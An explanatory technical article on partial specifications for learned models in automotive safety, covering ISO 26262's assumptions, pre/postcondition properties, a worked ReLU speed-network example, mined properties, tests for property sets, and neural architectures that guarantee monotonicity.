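# Partial specifications for machine-learning safety: what can be promised about a learned model

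## What a partial specification is and why learned models need one

A specification states what a piece of software must do. In conventional safety engineering, engineers write the specification first, programmers write code to meet it, and assessors check the code against it. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples. This produces a working component, but nobody has written down the correct output for inputs outside those examples.

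A partial specification is a set of properties that rules out some outputs for some inputs but does not fix the output everywhere. A property is an exact statement that a model either satisfies or violates. For example, "the speed never exceeds 5 when the distance is at most 10" is a property, but "the car drives carefully" is too vague to be one. Car engineers had an early reason to want such statements, because they already had a detailed safety standard for hand-written software and were starting to use learned components for perception.

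### The assumption of a complete specification

That standard is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. A team following it lists the hazards, sets a safety goal for each, and gives each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the highest risk. The team then refines the goals step by step into requirements for individual units of code, and afterwards tests the units first and the whole vehicle last. Engineers draw this process as a V, with specifications on the left arm and tests on the right. Each test compares the product with the specification at the same level, so where a specification is missing, the test has nothing to compare the product with.

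In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the certification company TÜV SÜD and the parts supplier Bosch described such a gap in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. They accepted that anti-lock brakes can be given a full technical specification, because the physical model of the car behind them is complete enough. A video-based emergency brake is harder to specify. Its safety goal might be to prevent unintended braking, which a team can refine into a rule against braking when the sensors detect no obstacle. The team must then define an obstacle in terms of a video signal, but it has only labeled sample recordings to work from.

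Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They cited psychological evidence that rules only partly capture such human categories, and that people also need examples. They suggested that this kind of perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". Developers use machine learning for these tasks because they cannot write the specification.

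Even a complete specification does not guarantee safety. Spanfelner and colleagues recount a court case about an airbag whose designers had equated an accident with a certain acceleration. The specification was complete and the code followed it, but a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. Engineers can at least study in advance where an explicit rule like this one oversimplifies, but they cannot do so for a rule that emerges from samples during development.

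### Why a training set does not fill the gap

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that training data is not a specification, even though it pairs inputs with correct outputs. A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a data set is finite. Nobody can guarantee that the data represents real driving conditions. Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so even a representative sample may contain few of them, and conditions change after data collection ends. Training also doesn't check the model, because a trained model agrees with its training set more or less by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

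Spanfelner and colleagues had made a similar point about testing. Thousands of hours of labelled driving cover a very small part of the possible situations. Conventional unit tests on a neural network can establish that each neuron computes correctly, but not whether the car brakes for the right things.

Salay and Czarnecki also put a number on the loss. They took the verification and testing methods that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 recommends for software, and judged for each one whether a team could still apply it with no specification to hand. For an integrity level a, the score is

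S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over the methods m. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is the method's weight at level a, which is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method and 1 if it only recommends it. If three methods had weights 2, 2 and 1 and only the first still applied, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Averaged over the four levels, the actual scores were 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing, so about half of the methods, by weight, no longer apply.

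Those two figures assume that a person can read the implementation and follow its logic, which is rarely true of a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki also scored a component with a specification but no readable logic, which got 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A component that lacks both can score no higher than the lower figure for each activity, so at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The low testing score comes almost entirely from the missing specification, so even an incomplete one should help testing most. The scores are rough, however, because they count methods using a yes-or-no judgement of each, and do not measure how many faults any method would have caught.

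### The strongest statement available

Salay and Czarnecki propose changing what the standard requires. If a team can specify a safety requirement completely, it would have to program the component without machine learning. Otherwise, it would supply the strongest partial specification it can write, together with a specification of the training and testing data.

Their example compares two requirements. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning, while "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be met using radar or laser ranging with ordinary signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the programmable requirement is stronger and will often be good enough. It is not enough when the car cannot avoid hitting something and must distinguish the person from other obstacles.

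To write a partial specification down, they use a form that software engineers have long used for ordinary programs. A precondition picks out the inputs that a property speaks about. A postcondition states what must be true of the output for those inputs. For a model F, the specification then reads:

for every input I, if I satisfies the precondition, then I and F(I) together satisfy the postcondition.

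A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification may allow many, but it must allow at least one, which rules out contradictory requirements. For example, no model can comply if one requirement limits speed to at most 5 at ten metres and another sets a minimum of 6 at the same distance.

Even the category "pedestrian" allows some statements of this type. One is a necessary condition. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so a detector should never give that label to anything taller. Salay and colleagues had set the limit at 9 feet in their 2017 paper, which shows that somebody has to choose these numbers. Another statement is a sufficient condition. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian, though a person in a wheelchair is one too. This condition is harder to write for a camera image, because nobody can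 define "leg" or "torso" in pixels either.

Salay and Czarnecki see uses for such properties throughout development. A team can use them to clean or generate data, to choose a type of model whose structure ensures that it satisfies a property, to steer training, and to check the trained model. During operation, a guard (a component outside the model that checks or replaces its output) can watch for violations.

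Other researchers use much the same form. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) considers a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial applications and instead proposes a "safety contract", which requires the output to meet a set of guarantees whenever the input meets a set of assumptions. The assumptions and guarantees are a precondition and a postcondition. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses *perception contracts*, which assign to each state of a system a set of possible perception outputs instead of a single one. This set must contain whatever the real perception module reports, at least over a stated range of environments.

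Burton doubts, however, that anyone can prove a contract for all inputs of a realistic system. The alternative is to require that the guarantee hold with at least some agreed probability. But that probability depends on how often each input occurs on the road, and nobody knows that distribution exactly.

Recent guidance for the car industry makes heavy use of such rates. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 to AI components and includes a method for deriving their safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that the recommended starting points include a definition of the input space and a set of safety properties. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) derives the requirement that a road-sign detector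 must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A single missed frame does not breach that requirement, so it is less strict than a property that must hold for every input, which one violation makes false.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver. The older standards offer little help. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448, its companion for hazards that arise without any malfunction, explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 26262 has been in its second edition since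 2018, and ISO has a draft successor to at least one part of it.

### A worked example

A very small network makes the vocabulary concrete. It takes one input, the distance d in metres to the nearest obstacle, between 0 and 100, and gives one output, the permitted speed v in metres per second:

v(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 5) + 0.2 ReLU(d − 10)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. This example has three ReLUs, whose outputs become positive one after another as the obstacle gets farther away. Many neural networks also consist largely of weighted sums and ReLUs, with far more of each.

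| d (m) | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − 5) | 0.2 ReLU(d − 10) | v (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 18 | 23 |

The permitted speed rises by 1 m/s for each metre of distance up to 5 metres, stays at 5 m/s between 5 and 10 metres, and then rises by 0.2 m/s for each further metre. Under Salay and Czarnecki's gate, nobody should train a network for this job, because a programmer could write the rule in a few lines. The example is useful because a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

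The partial specification consists of two properties.

- **Property 1:** if d is at most 10, then v is at most 5.
- **Property 2:** v never falls as d rises.

In Property 1, the precondition is "d is at most 10" and the postcondition is "v is at most 5". Property 2 requires the network to be *monotone* in d, which means that the output never falls when d rises and all other inputs stay fixed. Property 2 does not fit the single-input form above. Monotonicity is a two-input property, because a violation takes two distances, the larger of which gets the lower speed.

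The network satisfies both properties. Its slope is 1, then 0, then 0.2, so it is never negative, and v reaches 5 at five metres and stays there until ten. Very different networks would also satisfy them, including one that always outputs 0, with which the car never moves. Another is v = d/2, which permits 50 m/s (180 km/h) with an obstacle 100 metres ahead. The two properties rule out certain mistakes, and training determines the rest of the behaviour.

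Both properties are *global*, meaning that each is a claim about every input in the stated domain, here all distances from 0 to 100 metres. Property 1 is global even though its precondition confines it to the first 10 metres. A *local* property is a claim only about inputs around particular points, for example that v differs from v(7) by no more than 0.1 at any distance within half a metre of a measured 7 metres. This network satisfies that property because its output is flat there, but the property gives no information about the output at 40 metres.

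A property can be imposed on a model as a hard or a soft constraint. A *hard constraint* holds whatever the trained weights are. Property 1 would be a hard constraint if the network's last step capped the speed at 5 m/s whenever d is at most 10. A *soft constraint* is only an incentive during training, such as a penalty each time the network permits more than 5 m/s at a training distance below ten metres. Property 2 is not a hard constraint in the network as written, because it depends on the values of the weights. If the last weight were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the permitted speed would start to fall beyond ten metres, reaching −13 m/s at 100 metres.

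The same network shows what a finite list of examples can miss. Take the four rows of the table as a training set, and add to the network the term

3 ReLU(d − 6) − 6 ReLU(d − 7) + 3 ReLU(d − 8)

This term is zero up to 6 metres and from 8 metres on, so the new network reproduces all four rows exactly. Between 6 and 8 metres the term forms a spike 3 m/s high, and at 7 metres the new network permits 8 m/s. That distance is a *counterexample* to Property 1, meaning a concrete input on which the model violates the property. The pair of distances 7 and 10 metres, with permitted speeds of 8 and 5 m/s, is a counterexample to Property 2.

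## Choosing the properties and writing them down

Somebody had to decide that the speed network may permit at most 5 m/s and that this limit applies within ten metres, because training data doesn't determine either number. A safety team can get them by starting from a harm and working down to the model's inputs and outputs.

### From a hazard to a formula

The work takes five steps, shown here for the speed network.

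1. Name the harm. Here, the car hits a person and seriously injures them.
2. Find the model outputs that contribute to it. The network outputs only a permitted speed, so the dangerous outputs are high speeds. Suppose the team considers any impact above 5 m/s unacceptable.
3. State the inputs for which those outputs are unacceptable. Suppose the car may travel ten metres before its brakes have any effect. Speeds above 5 m/s are then unacceptable whenever the obstacle is ten metres away or less.
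4. Fix the units and the domain. Distance d is in metres, from 0 to 100, and speed v is in metres per second.
5. Write the formula: for every d from 0 to 100, if d ≤ 10 then v(d) ≤ 5.

The result is Property 1, which still allows a collision at 5 m/s (18 km/h). It also depends on two assumptions about injuries and brakes, which nobody can confirm by examining the network.

Step 4 matters because developers usually rescale a network's inputs before training. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses this mismatch between the problem's quantities and the network's numbers as the "embedding gap". If a developer divides all distances by 100, the network's input runs from 0 to 1, and ten metres becomes 0.1. An engineer who forgets this and writes "input at most 10" has applied the property to every distance. The speed network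 would then violate the property at every distance beyond ten metres, although nothing is wrong with the network.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows such a chain for a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The harm is an unintended lane departure or a collision. The top requirement is that the car stays within a safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A camera and a learned lane detector estimate how far the car is from the lane centre. From the top requirement, the team derived that the error in this estimate must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Other figures in the paper imply 100 frames per second, so the car can tolerate an error above that limit for about 1.4 seconds.

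The chain ends in numerical requirements that a model developer can test. The detector must classify at least 88.9% of cases correctly, find more than 91% of the real lane markings, and be right in more than 99.5% of its detections. For the markings it finds, the mean squared error in position must be below "0.66 m".

Two of these numbers are questionable. A calculation of how errors build up over 143 frames gave a required accuracy of 97.3%, but the team settled on 88.9%, citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system. The limit on mean squared error confuses metres with square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a constant error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate. The limit that matches the car's tolerance is 0.66², or about 0.44 square metres.

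Shahbeigi and colleagues also offer a template for writing requirements on a learned component. Its fields are the context, the condition, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs over which to judge it, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence. The context is a part of the operating domain (the conditions under which a system is declared fit for use), such as highway driving in sunshine. The team then adds other parts, such as rain, until they cover the whole domain.

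A team that looks only for wrong outputs in step 2 will miss dangerous outputs that are correct. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe a lane-keeping model that accurately measures the distance to a lane marking, but road workers have removed the marking and left visible traces of it. The output is correct by the standard used in training, but the car drifts into the next lane. They therefore distinguish a bound on accuracy, which compares the output with a reference value, from a safety threshold, which engineers derive from the system around the model.

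### Kinds of property

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) collects the properties that researchers had stated, often only implicitly, in papers on attacking and verifying networks. The table lists the kinds that matter most for a partial specification, including two from Salay and Czarnecki. F is the model, and each formula must hold for all inputs x and x′ in the domain.

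| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input region to output range | if P(x), then Q(F(x)) | No "clear of conflict" while another aircraft approaches from straight ahead |
| Sufficient condition for a class | if C(x), then F(x) = yes | A standing figure with a head, torso, arms and legs is a pedestrian |
| Necessary condition for a class | if F(x) = yes, then C(x) | Anything labelled a pedestrian is under 8 feet tall |
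| Monotonicity | if x ≤ x′, then F(x) ≤ F(x′) | A higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal |
| Invariance | F(g(x)) = F(x) | Moving a pedestrian within the image leaves the label unchanged |
| Equivariance | F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) | Reordering a list of people reorders the decisions about them |
| Limited rate of change | distance between F(x) and F(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′ | A small change in measured distance causes only a small change in speed |

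The aircraft example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its prototype networks became the standard test case for verifiers after *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could prove properties of them. A network receives five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft. It picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. To turn "straight ahead" into a precondition, an engineer has to choose an interval of angles.

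A necessary condition is an input-to-output property in reverse, so the model must answer no if the condition fails. It is easiest to use when a sensor other than the camera, such as radar, can measure the height. For conditions about body parts, Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body with a jointed wire-frame figure, but developers must still fit part of this description to examples.

A network is invariant to a transformation g of its input if the output stays the same, and equivariant if the output changes in a matching way g′. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a network that receives each hospital worker's probability of infection and decides whom to test. Reordering the staff list should not change who gets tested. Reordering is easy to define exactly, but "the same street in snow" is not, so researchers usually test that kind of invariance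 on altered images.

Some kinds of fairness also fit the invariance formula. Bollig requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. But as Seshia and colleagues point out, many definitions of fairness concern whole populations. Demographic parity, for example, requires the probability of an outcome to be independent of a sensitive attribute, so no single pair of applicants can show that a model violates it.

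For the speed network, a limit of L = 1 on the rate of change means the permitted speed changes by at most 1 m/s per metre. The network satisfies this limit because its steepest slope is 1. The version with a spike at seven metres violates it because the spike has slopes of 3 and −3.

The local form of this limit, robustness, has received the most research. It requires that any change smaller than ε to a chosen input move the output by at most δ. For a classifier, the usual requirement is that the label stay the same. This is workable around individual inputs but too strict to impose everywhere. In a domain without gaps, any input can be reached from any other in steps smaller than ε, so if no step may change the label, the classifier must give every input the same label. Confidence-based robustness, a later variant that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, avoids this by letting the label change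 near the boundary between classes.

Equivalence between two networks is another addition to the 2018 catalogue. If a small network picks the same class as a large one for every input in a region, a team can use the small one there instead. Bollig writes this and the other exact properties in one logical language, which combines linear arithmetic with statements of the form "network N maps x to y". For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle decide whether any formula in this language is true. Practical tools accept a narrower range of formulas, and as of 2025 the standard file format for verifiers could refer to only one network at a time.

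### Hand-written and mined properties

People tend to write a few properties that are mostly right and leave most inputs uncovered. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured this on a model that predicts the data rate of a mobile network from the four previous rates. The hand-written properties assumed that a steady rise or fall would continue and that a stable rate would stay where it was. They covered 41% of the held-out data points and were right about 90% of those.

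AutoSpec derives properties from labelled data instead. It fits a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data according to whether one input is above or below a threshold. Each final branch of the tree corresponds to a box in the input space, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. AutoSpec then adds an output range to each box. For a classifier, this is the most common label among the data points inside. For a numerical output, it covers values within one standard deviation of the mean output of those points. The method discards boxes that contain no data and output ranges too wide to be useful.

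On the data-rate task, AutoSpec covered nearly all the held-out points and was right about 72% of them. Coverage was high because the branches of a tree divide up the whole input space. The outermost boxes can extend without limit, so the tree covers even places far from any data.

The 28% of misses are more serious because the recorded true value at those points lay outside the range AutoSpec had set, so a perfect predictor would violate the property. Using one standard deviation makes such misses likely. If the values in a box follow a bell curve, about a third of the data that produced the range already lies outside it. A simpler method that cut each input into ten equal intervals did better on this task, with nearly the same coverage and 78% right.

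AutoSpec has the advantage on problems with more inputs. On an intrusion-detection task with 78 inputs, the experts could not write any properties and the simple grid ran out of time after six hours, while AutoSpec was right about 99.96% of the points. With 4,096 inputs, it was right about 43%.

Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee to each property. With 50,000 data points and a measured accuracy of 97%, the true accuracy is at least 96.45% with 95% confidence. However, this accuracy counts every point outside the box as correct, so a property whose box holds 1% of the data would score 99% even if it were wrong about every point in the box. The calculation also assumes that the property was chosen before the data were drawn, but AutoSpec uses the same data to choose the property and to measure its accuracy.

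Even so, the team found a real fault when they checked a small network against the mined properties. The verifier produced an input where the data rate had been rising steadily, but the network predicted a sharp drop.

Other researchers mine specifications from the trained model itself. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023), Geng, Le and colleagues define a *neural activation pattern* as a set of ReLUs that must be active and another set that must be inactive. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. To mine a pattern for the digit 0, they run the training images of zeros through the network and count how often each ReLU is active. With a setting of 0.99, the pattern requires a ReLU to be active if it was active for at least 99% of the zeros, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every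 input with this pattern as a 0.

Patterns were developed as an alternative to neighbourhoods of training images, which cover very little. In one example, a test image of a 1 differs from the closest training image by up to 0.53 in a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel is enough to make the network read it as an 8. Any neighbourhood large enough to include the test image would therefore also include a misclassified image. Neighbourhoods of training images covered none of the test images, while verified patterns covered up to 84%.

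The setting involves a tradeoff between coverage and precision. At 1.00, 967 of the 980 test images of zeros follow the pattern for 0, but so do 20 images of other digits. At 0.99, only 775 images of zeros follow it, along with one image of another digit.

*Prophecy*, a tool by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), finds similar rules by fitting a decision tree to the activations. Users can choose whether the tree learns from the model's predictions, from whether those predictions were correct, or from both. One rule for the digit 5 was right for every test image it applied to and covered 78% of the fives. A rule for the digit 2 was right 95% of the time but covered only 18% of the twos.

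Mined properties can inherit errors from their source. Suppose the speed network's training data includes readings from a faulty sensor that logged 8 m/s at distances close to seven metres. A data-mining tool could then produce the property "between 6.9 and 7.1 metres, v is between 7 and 9". The network with the dangerous spike satisfies this property, and the original network fails it.

Mining the model is riskier still, because the result describes what the model does. For example, the faulty speed network has a last weight of −0.2, so its speed falls beyond ten metres. Its third ReLU is active at exactly those distances, and a tool could find the rule "if the third ReLU is active, v is below 5". A verifier would prove this rule, even though it merely records the defect. Geng and colleagues show a real case in which a test image labelled 7 follows their verified pattern for the digit 1.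 The proof establishes only that the network answers 1 for that image.

Mined properties are therefore best treated as candidates for a person to review. Salay and Czarnecki ask that a person be able to understand the limits of any specification by examining it. An engineer can do this for a property that sets a range for each of four data rates. A reviewer can judge almost nothing from a list of active neurons in a thousand-neuron network, although the list can still help to explain or monitor the model.

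### Testing a set of properties

A set of properties can be useless even if each formula looks sensible. Four failures are common enough to test for before anyone trains or verifies a model.

The properties may contradict each other, so that no model can satisfy them all. For properties about single inputs, a solver can search for a legal input where no output is permitted. If the properties assign output ranges to input boxes, it is enough to check each pair of properties for input boxes that overlap and output ranges that do not. Properties that relate two inputs need more care, because checking one input at a time can miss a contradiction. For example, "at least 4 m/s at two metres" and "at most 3 m/s at twenty metres" permit some output at every distance, but no model can satisfy both and also be monotone. The most direct way to show that a set of properties is consistent is to give one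 function, however crude, that satisfies them all. For Properties 1 and 2, a network that always outputs 0 is enough.

A precondition may be empty, meaning that no input in the domain satisfies it. A mistake in units can cause this, such as writing "input at least 10" for a distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A verifier then reports the property as proved, because no input can violate it. To catch this, an engineer can replace the postcondition with an impossible one, such as "v is both above and below 5", and run the verifier again. If it still reports a proof, the precondition is empty.

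A precondition that almost no inputs satisfy passes that test, so it also helps to count how many recorded inputs satisfy it. For example, when Prophecy cannot prove a rule for a whole region, it narrows the region, if necessary to a single known example, where the proof always succeeds. A proved rule may therefore cover very few inputs.

A property may also be true but irrelevant to the harm. Seshia and colleagues raise this objection to much of the work on robustness, because some misclassifications matter far more than others and their effect on the whole system is often unclear. In the speed network, v(40) and v(40.5) differ by no more than 0.1 m/s, but it is hard to see how a difference of 0.2 m/s would hurt anyone. In the case of the removed lane markings, the property "the measured distance is accurate" holds while the car leaves its lane. A team can test relevance in simulation by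 forcing the model to violate the property and checking whether the hazard follows, and by looking for the hazard while the property holds.

Testing the properties on deliberately faulty models also helps show which faults they catch. The rule v = d permits 10 m/s at ten metres, which violates Property 1 but not Property 2. The network with the −0.2 weight violates only Property 2, so each property catches a fault that the other misses. A property requiring only that the speed never exceed 100 m/s would catch neither fault.

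Finally, a useless model may satisfy every property. The constant 0 satisfies Properties 1 and 2, and an ACAS Xu network that always advised a strong left turn would never wrongly advise "clear of conflict". One can check for this by testing every constant output, or every constant label for a classifier, against the full set of properties.

If a useless model passes, the set needs a property that requires the model to do its job. For the speed network, this could be "if d is at least 50, then v is at least 10". The original network passes, since it permits 13 m/s at 50 metres, while a model that always outputs 0 fails. The overly fast rule v = d/2 still passes, so the team might add an overall limit of 25 m/s, which the original network also meets.

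Requiring a minimum speed can create a hazard. If a broken sensor reports 100 metres when a person is standing in front of the car, a network that satisfies the new property has to permit at least 10 m/s, because the distance reading is its only input.

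## Building monotonicity into a model

Whether the speed network satisfies Property 2 depends on its trained weights. A developer can make the property a hard constraint by choosing a network structure that is monotone whatever weights training produces. The developer could instead train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotone, but would have to repeat the proof after every training run.

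A monotone structure also makes Property 1 easy to check. If the permitted speed never falls with distance, the highest speed within ten metres is the speed at ten metres. The single evaluation v(10) = 5 therefore proves Property 1 for every distance up to ten metres.

### Non-negative weights

The oldest method is to allow no negative weights. A layer of a network computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and σ an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose that no weight is negative and that σ never falls as its input rises. The proof of monotonicity is short:

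1. Take two inputs with x ≤ x′, meaning that no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of x′.
2. Multiplying by non-negative weights and adding up keeps the order, so Wx ≤ Wx′.
3. Adding the same constants to both sides gives Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b.
4. Since σ never falls, σ(Wx + b) ≤ σ(Wx′ + b).
5. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the same argument carries the order through to the final output.

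The constants in b can have any sign. To keep the weights non-negative, developers usually train an unrestricted number u for each weight and use |u| or u² as the weight. If the output should fall as an input rises, they negate that input first.

With ReLUs, however, this rule excludes many monotone functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. ReLU is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function. The whole network is therefore convex, so with a single input its slope can never decrease.

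The speed network's slope drops from 1 to 0 at five metres. No ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent this, because such networks are convex and the slope of a convex function never decreases. The line from v(0) = 0 to v(10) = 5 passes through 2.5 at five metres, where the correct value is 5. A convex function cannot rise above the line between two of its points, so any such network, whatever its size, must be wrong by at least 1.25 m/s at 0, 5 or 10 metres. If it outputs 0 at zero metres and satisfies Property 1, it can permit at most 2.5 m/s at five metres, half the intended speed.

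*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives √x as another example. These networks differ from it by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate even some convex functions, such as the maximum of several numbers. An ordinary network can compute the larger of x and y as x + ReLU(y − x), but that requires a negative weight.

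Other activation functions avoid the problem. A threshold function is 0 below some level and 1 above it, so it isn't convex. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of thresholds with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of inputs between 0 and 1. Earlier constructions needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. For some monotone functions, however, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while a threshold network with unrestricted weights needs only polynomially many.

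Thresholds are also hard to train, because training relies on slopes and a threshold's slope is zero almost everywhere. Developers have so far used smooth versions instead, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that sigmoids can still make training slow. Sigmoids also limit the network's output to a fixed range, so the network cannot continue a rising trend beyond the data.

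### Designs that can bend both ways

Joseph Sill's monotonic networks of 1998 use maximums and minimums. They sort linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, take the maximum within each group, and output the smallest of these maximums:

f(x) = min over groups k of [ max over j in group k of (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ) ]

Each linear function is monotone, and taking a maximum or minimum of monotone functions keeps them monotone. A maximum bends the graph upwards and a minimum bends it downwards, so the result need not be convex. The speed network can be written with the two operations in the opposite order:

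v(d) = max(min(d, 5), min(d, 3 + 0.2d))

| d (m) | min(d, 5) | min(d, 3 + 0.2d) | v (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5 | 23 | 23 |

These are the speeds that the original network permits. In Sill's order, the same function is min(d, max(5, 3 + 0.2d)).

Sill proved that min-max networks can approximate every monotone function of inputs between 0 and 1. They are harder to train, because a single linear function determines the output at any input, so each training example adjusts only that function. In a comparison by Sartor and colleagues, a min-max network diagnosed heart disease with 75% accuracy, while the other monotone networks reached 86% to 94%.

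*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds a small monotone network after each maximum and proves that this design can also approximate monotone functions, provided their slopes are bounded. In the proof, the added networks pass their input through unchanged, so the approximating power comes from the maximums and minimums. The added networks may still make training easier.

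**Lattices.** A lattice is a look-up table that fills in values between its entries. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and a table value θ at each corner of the square, the output is

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)θ₀₀ + x(1 − y)θ₁₀ + (1 − x)y θ₀₁ + xy θ₁₁

The function's slope in x is (1 − y)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + y(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁), so it is monotone in x exactly when θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. A training program can enforce these two inequalities directly. With one input, a table with the values 0, 5, 5 and 23 at 0, 5, 10 and 100 metres reproduces the speed network.

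A fine enough table can approximate any continuous monotone function, but its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two table positions per input, twenty inputs require 2²⁰ entries, about a million. Deep lattice networks, which *DIM* (2025) reviews among other monotone designs, combine learned tables with piecewise-linear curves that rescale individual inputs.

**Reflected activations.** Another solution is to pair ReLU with its reflection, −ReLU(−z), which equals z for negative z and 0 otherwise. The reflection is also monotone, but it bends downwards. With one neuron of each kind, the speed network needs no negative weights:

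v(d) = 5 + min(d − 5, 0) + 0.2 max(d − 10, 0)

In 2023, Runje and Shankaranarayana proposed a network that mixed ReLU, its reflection and a third, bounded activation. Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. Four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its reflection. This works because a ReLU applied after a reflected ReLU can form a ramp from 0 to 1, and a steep enough ramp is almost a threshold.

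They also found that a four-layer network of ordinary ReLUs can do the same if every weight is zero or negative. Two successive sign changes cancel, so the network remains monotone, and the ReLU between them acts as its own reflection. Such a network is sensitive to its starting values, however. For training, they therefore use layers of the form

y = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays level, and multiplying it by a negative weight reverses the direction, so neither term can fall. The weights can then take any sign. The proofs require an activation that levels off on at least one side. Sartor and colleagues left open whether leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, would also work.

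**A limited slope plus a linear term.** Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from a network g whose slope in each input stays between −λ and λ. They then add a straight line for each input in the set S that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of xᵢ for i in S)

The slope of f in each of these inputs lies between 0 and 2λ, so f never decreases when one of them increases. For the speed network, λ = 0.5 is enough, because subtracting 0.5d from v leaves a function g with slopes 0.5, −0.5 and −0.3, all between −0.5 and 0.5.

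The limit must apply to each input separately. If it applied to the combined (Euclidean) slope, g could not fall at the full rate λ in two inputs at once, so f could not be flat in both. To enforce the limit, the training program adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving each neuron and scales those weights down if the sum exceeds λ^(1/D), where D is the number of layers. ReLUs work poorly here because they flatten part of the signal, which may keep the network from reaching the steepest slopes allowed. Nolte and colleagues instead sort the numbers within small groups of neurons, which introduces bends without reducing the slope.

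The developer must choose λ in advance, and the network cannot represent any function steeper than 2λ. A version with slightly different scaling can provably approximate every monotone function within that limit. Nolte and colleagues had no such proof for the scaling they use in practice, but they found no function that it failed to fit. The slope limit also bounds how much a small sensor error can change the output.

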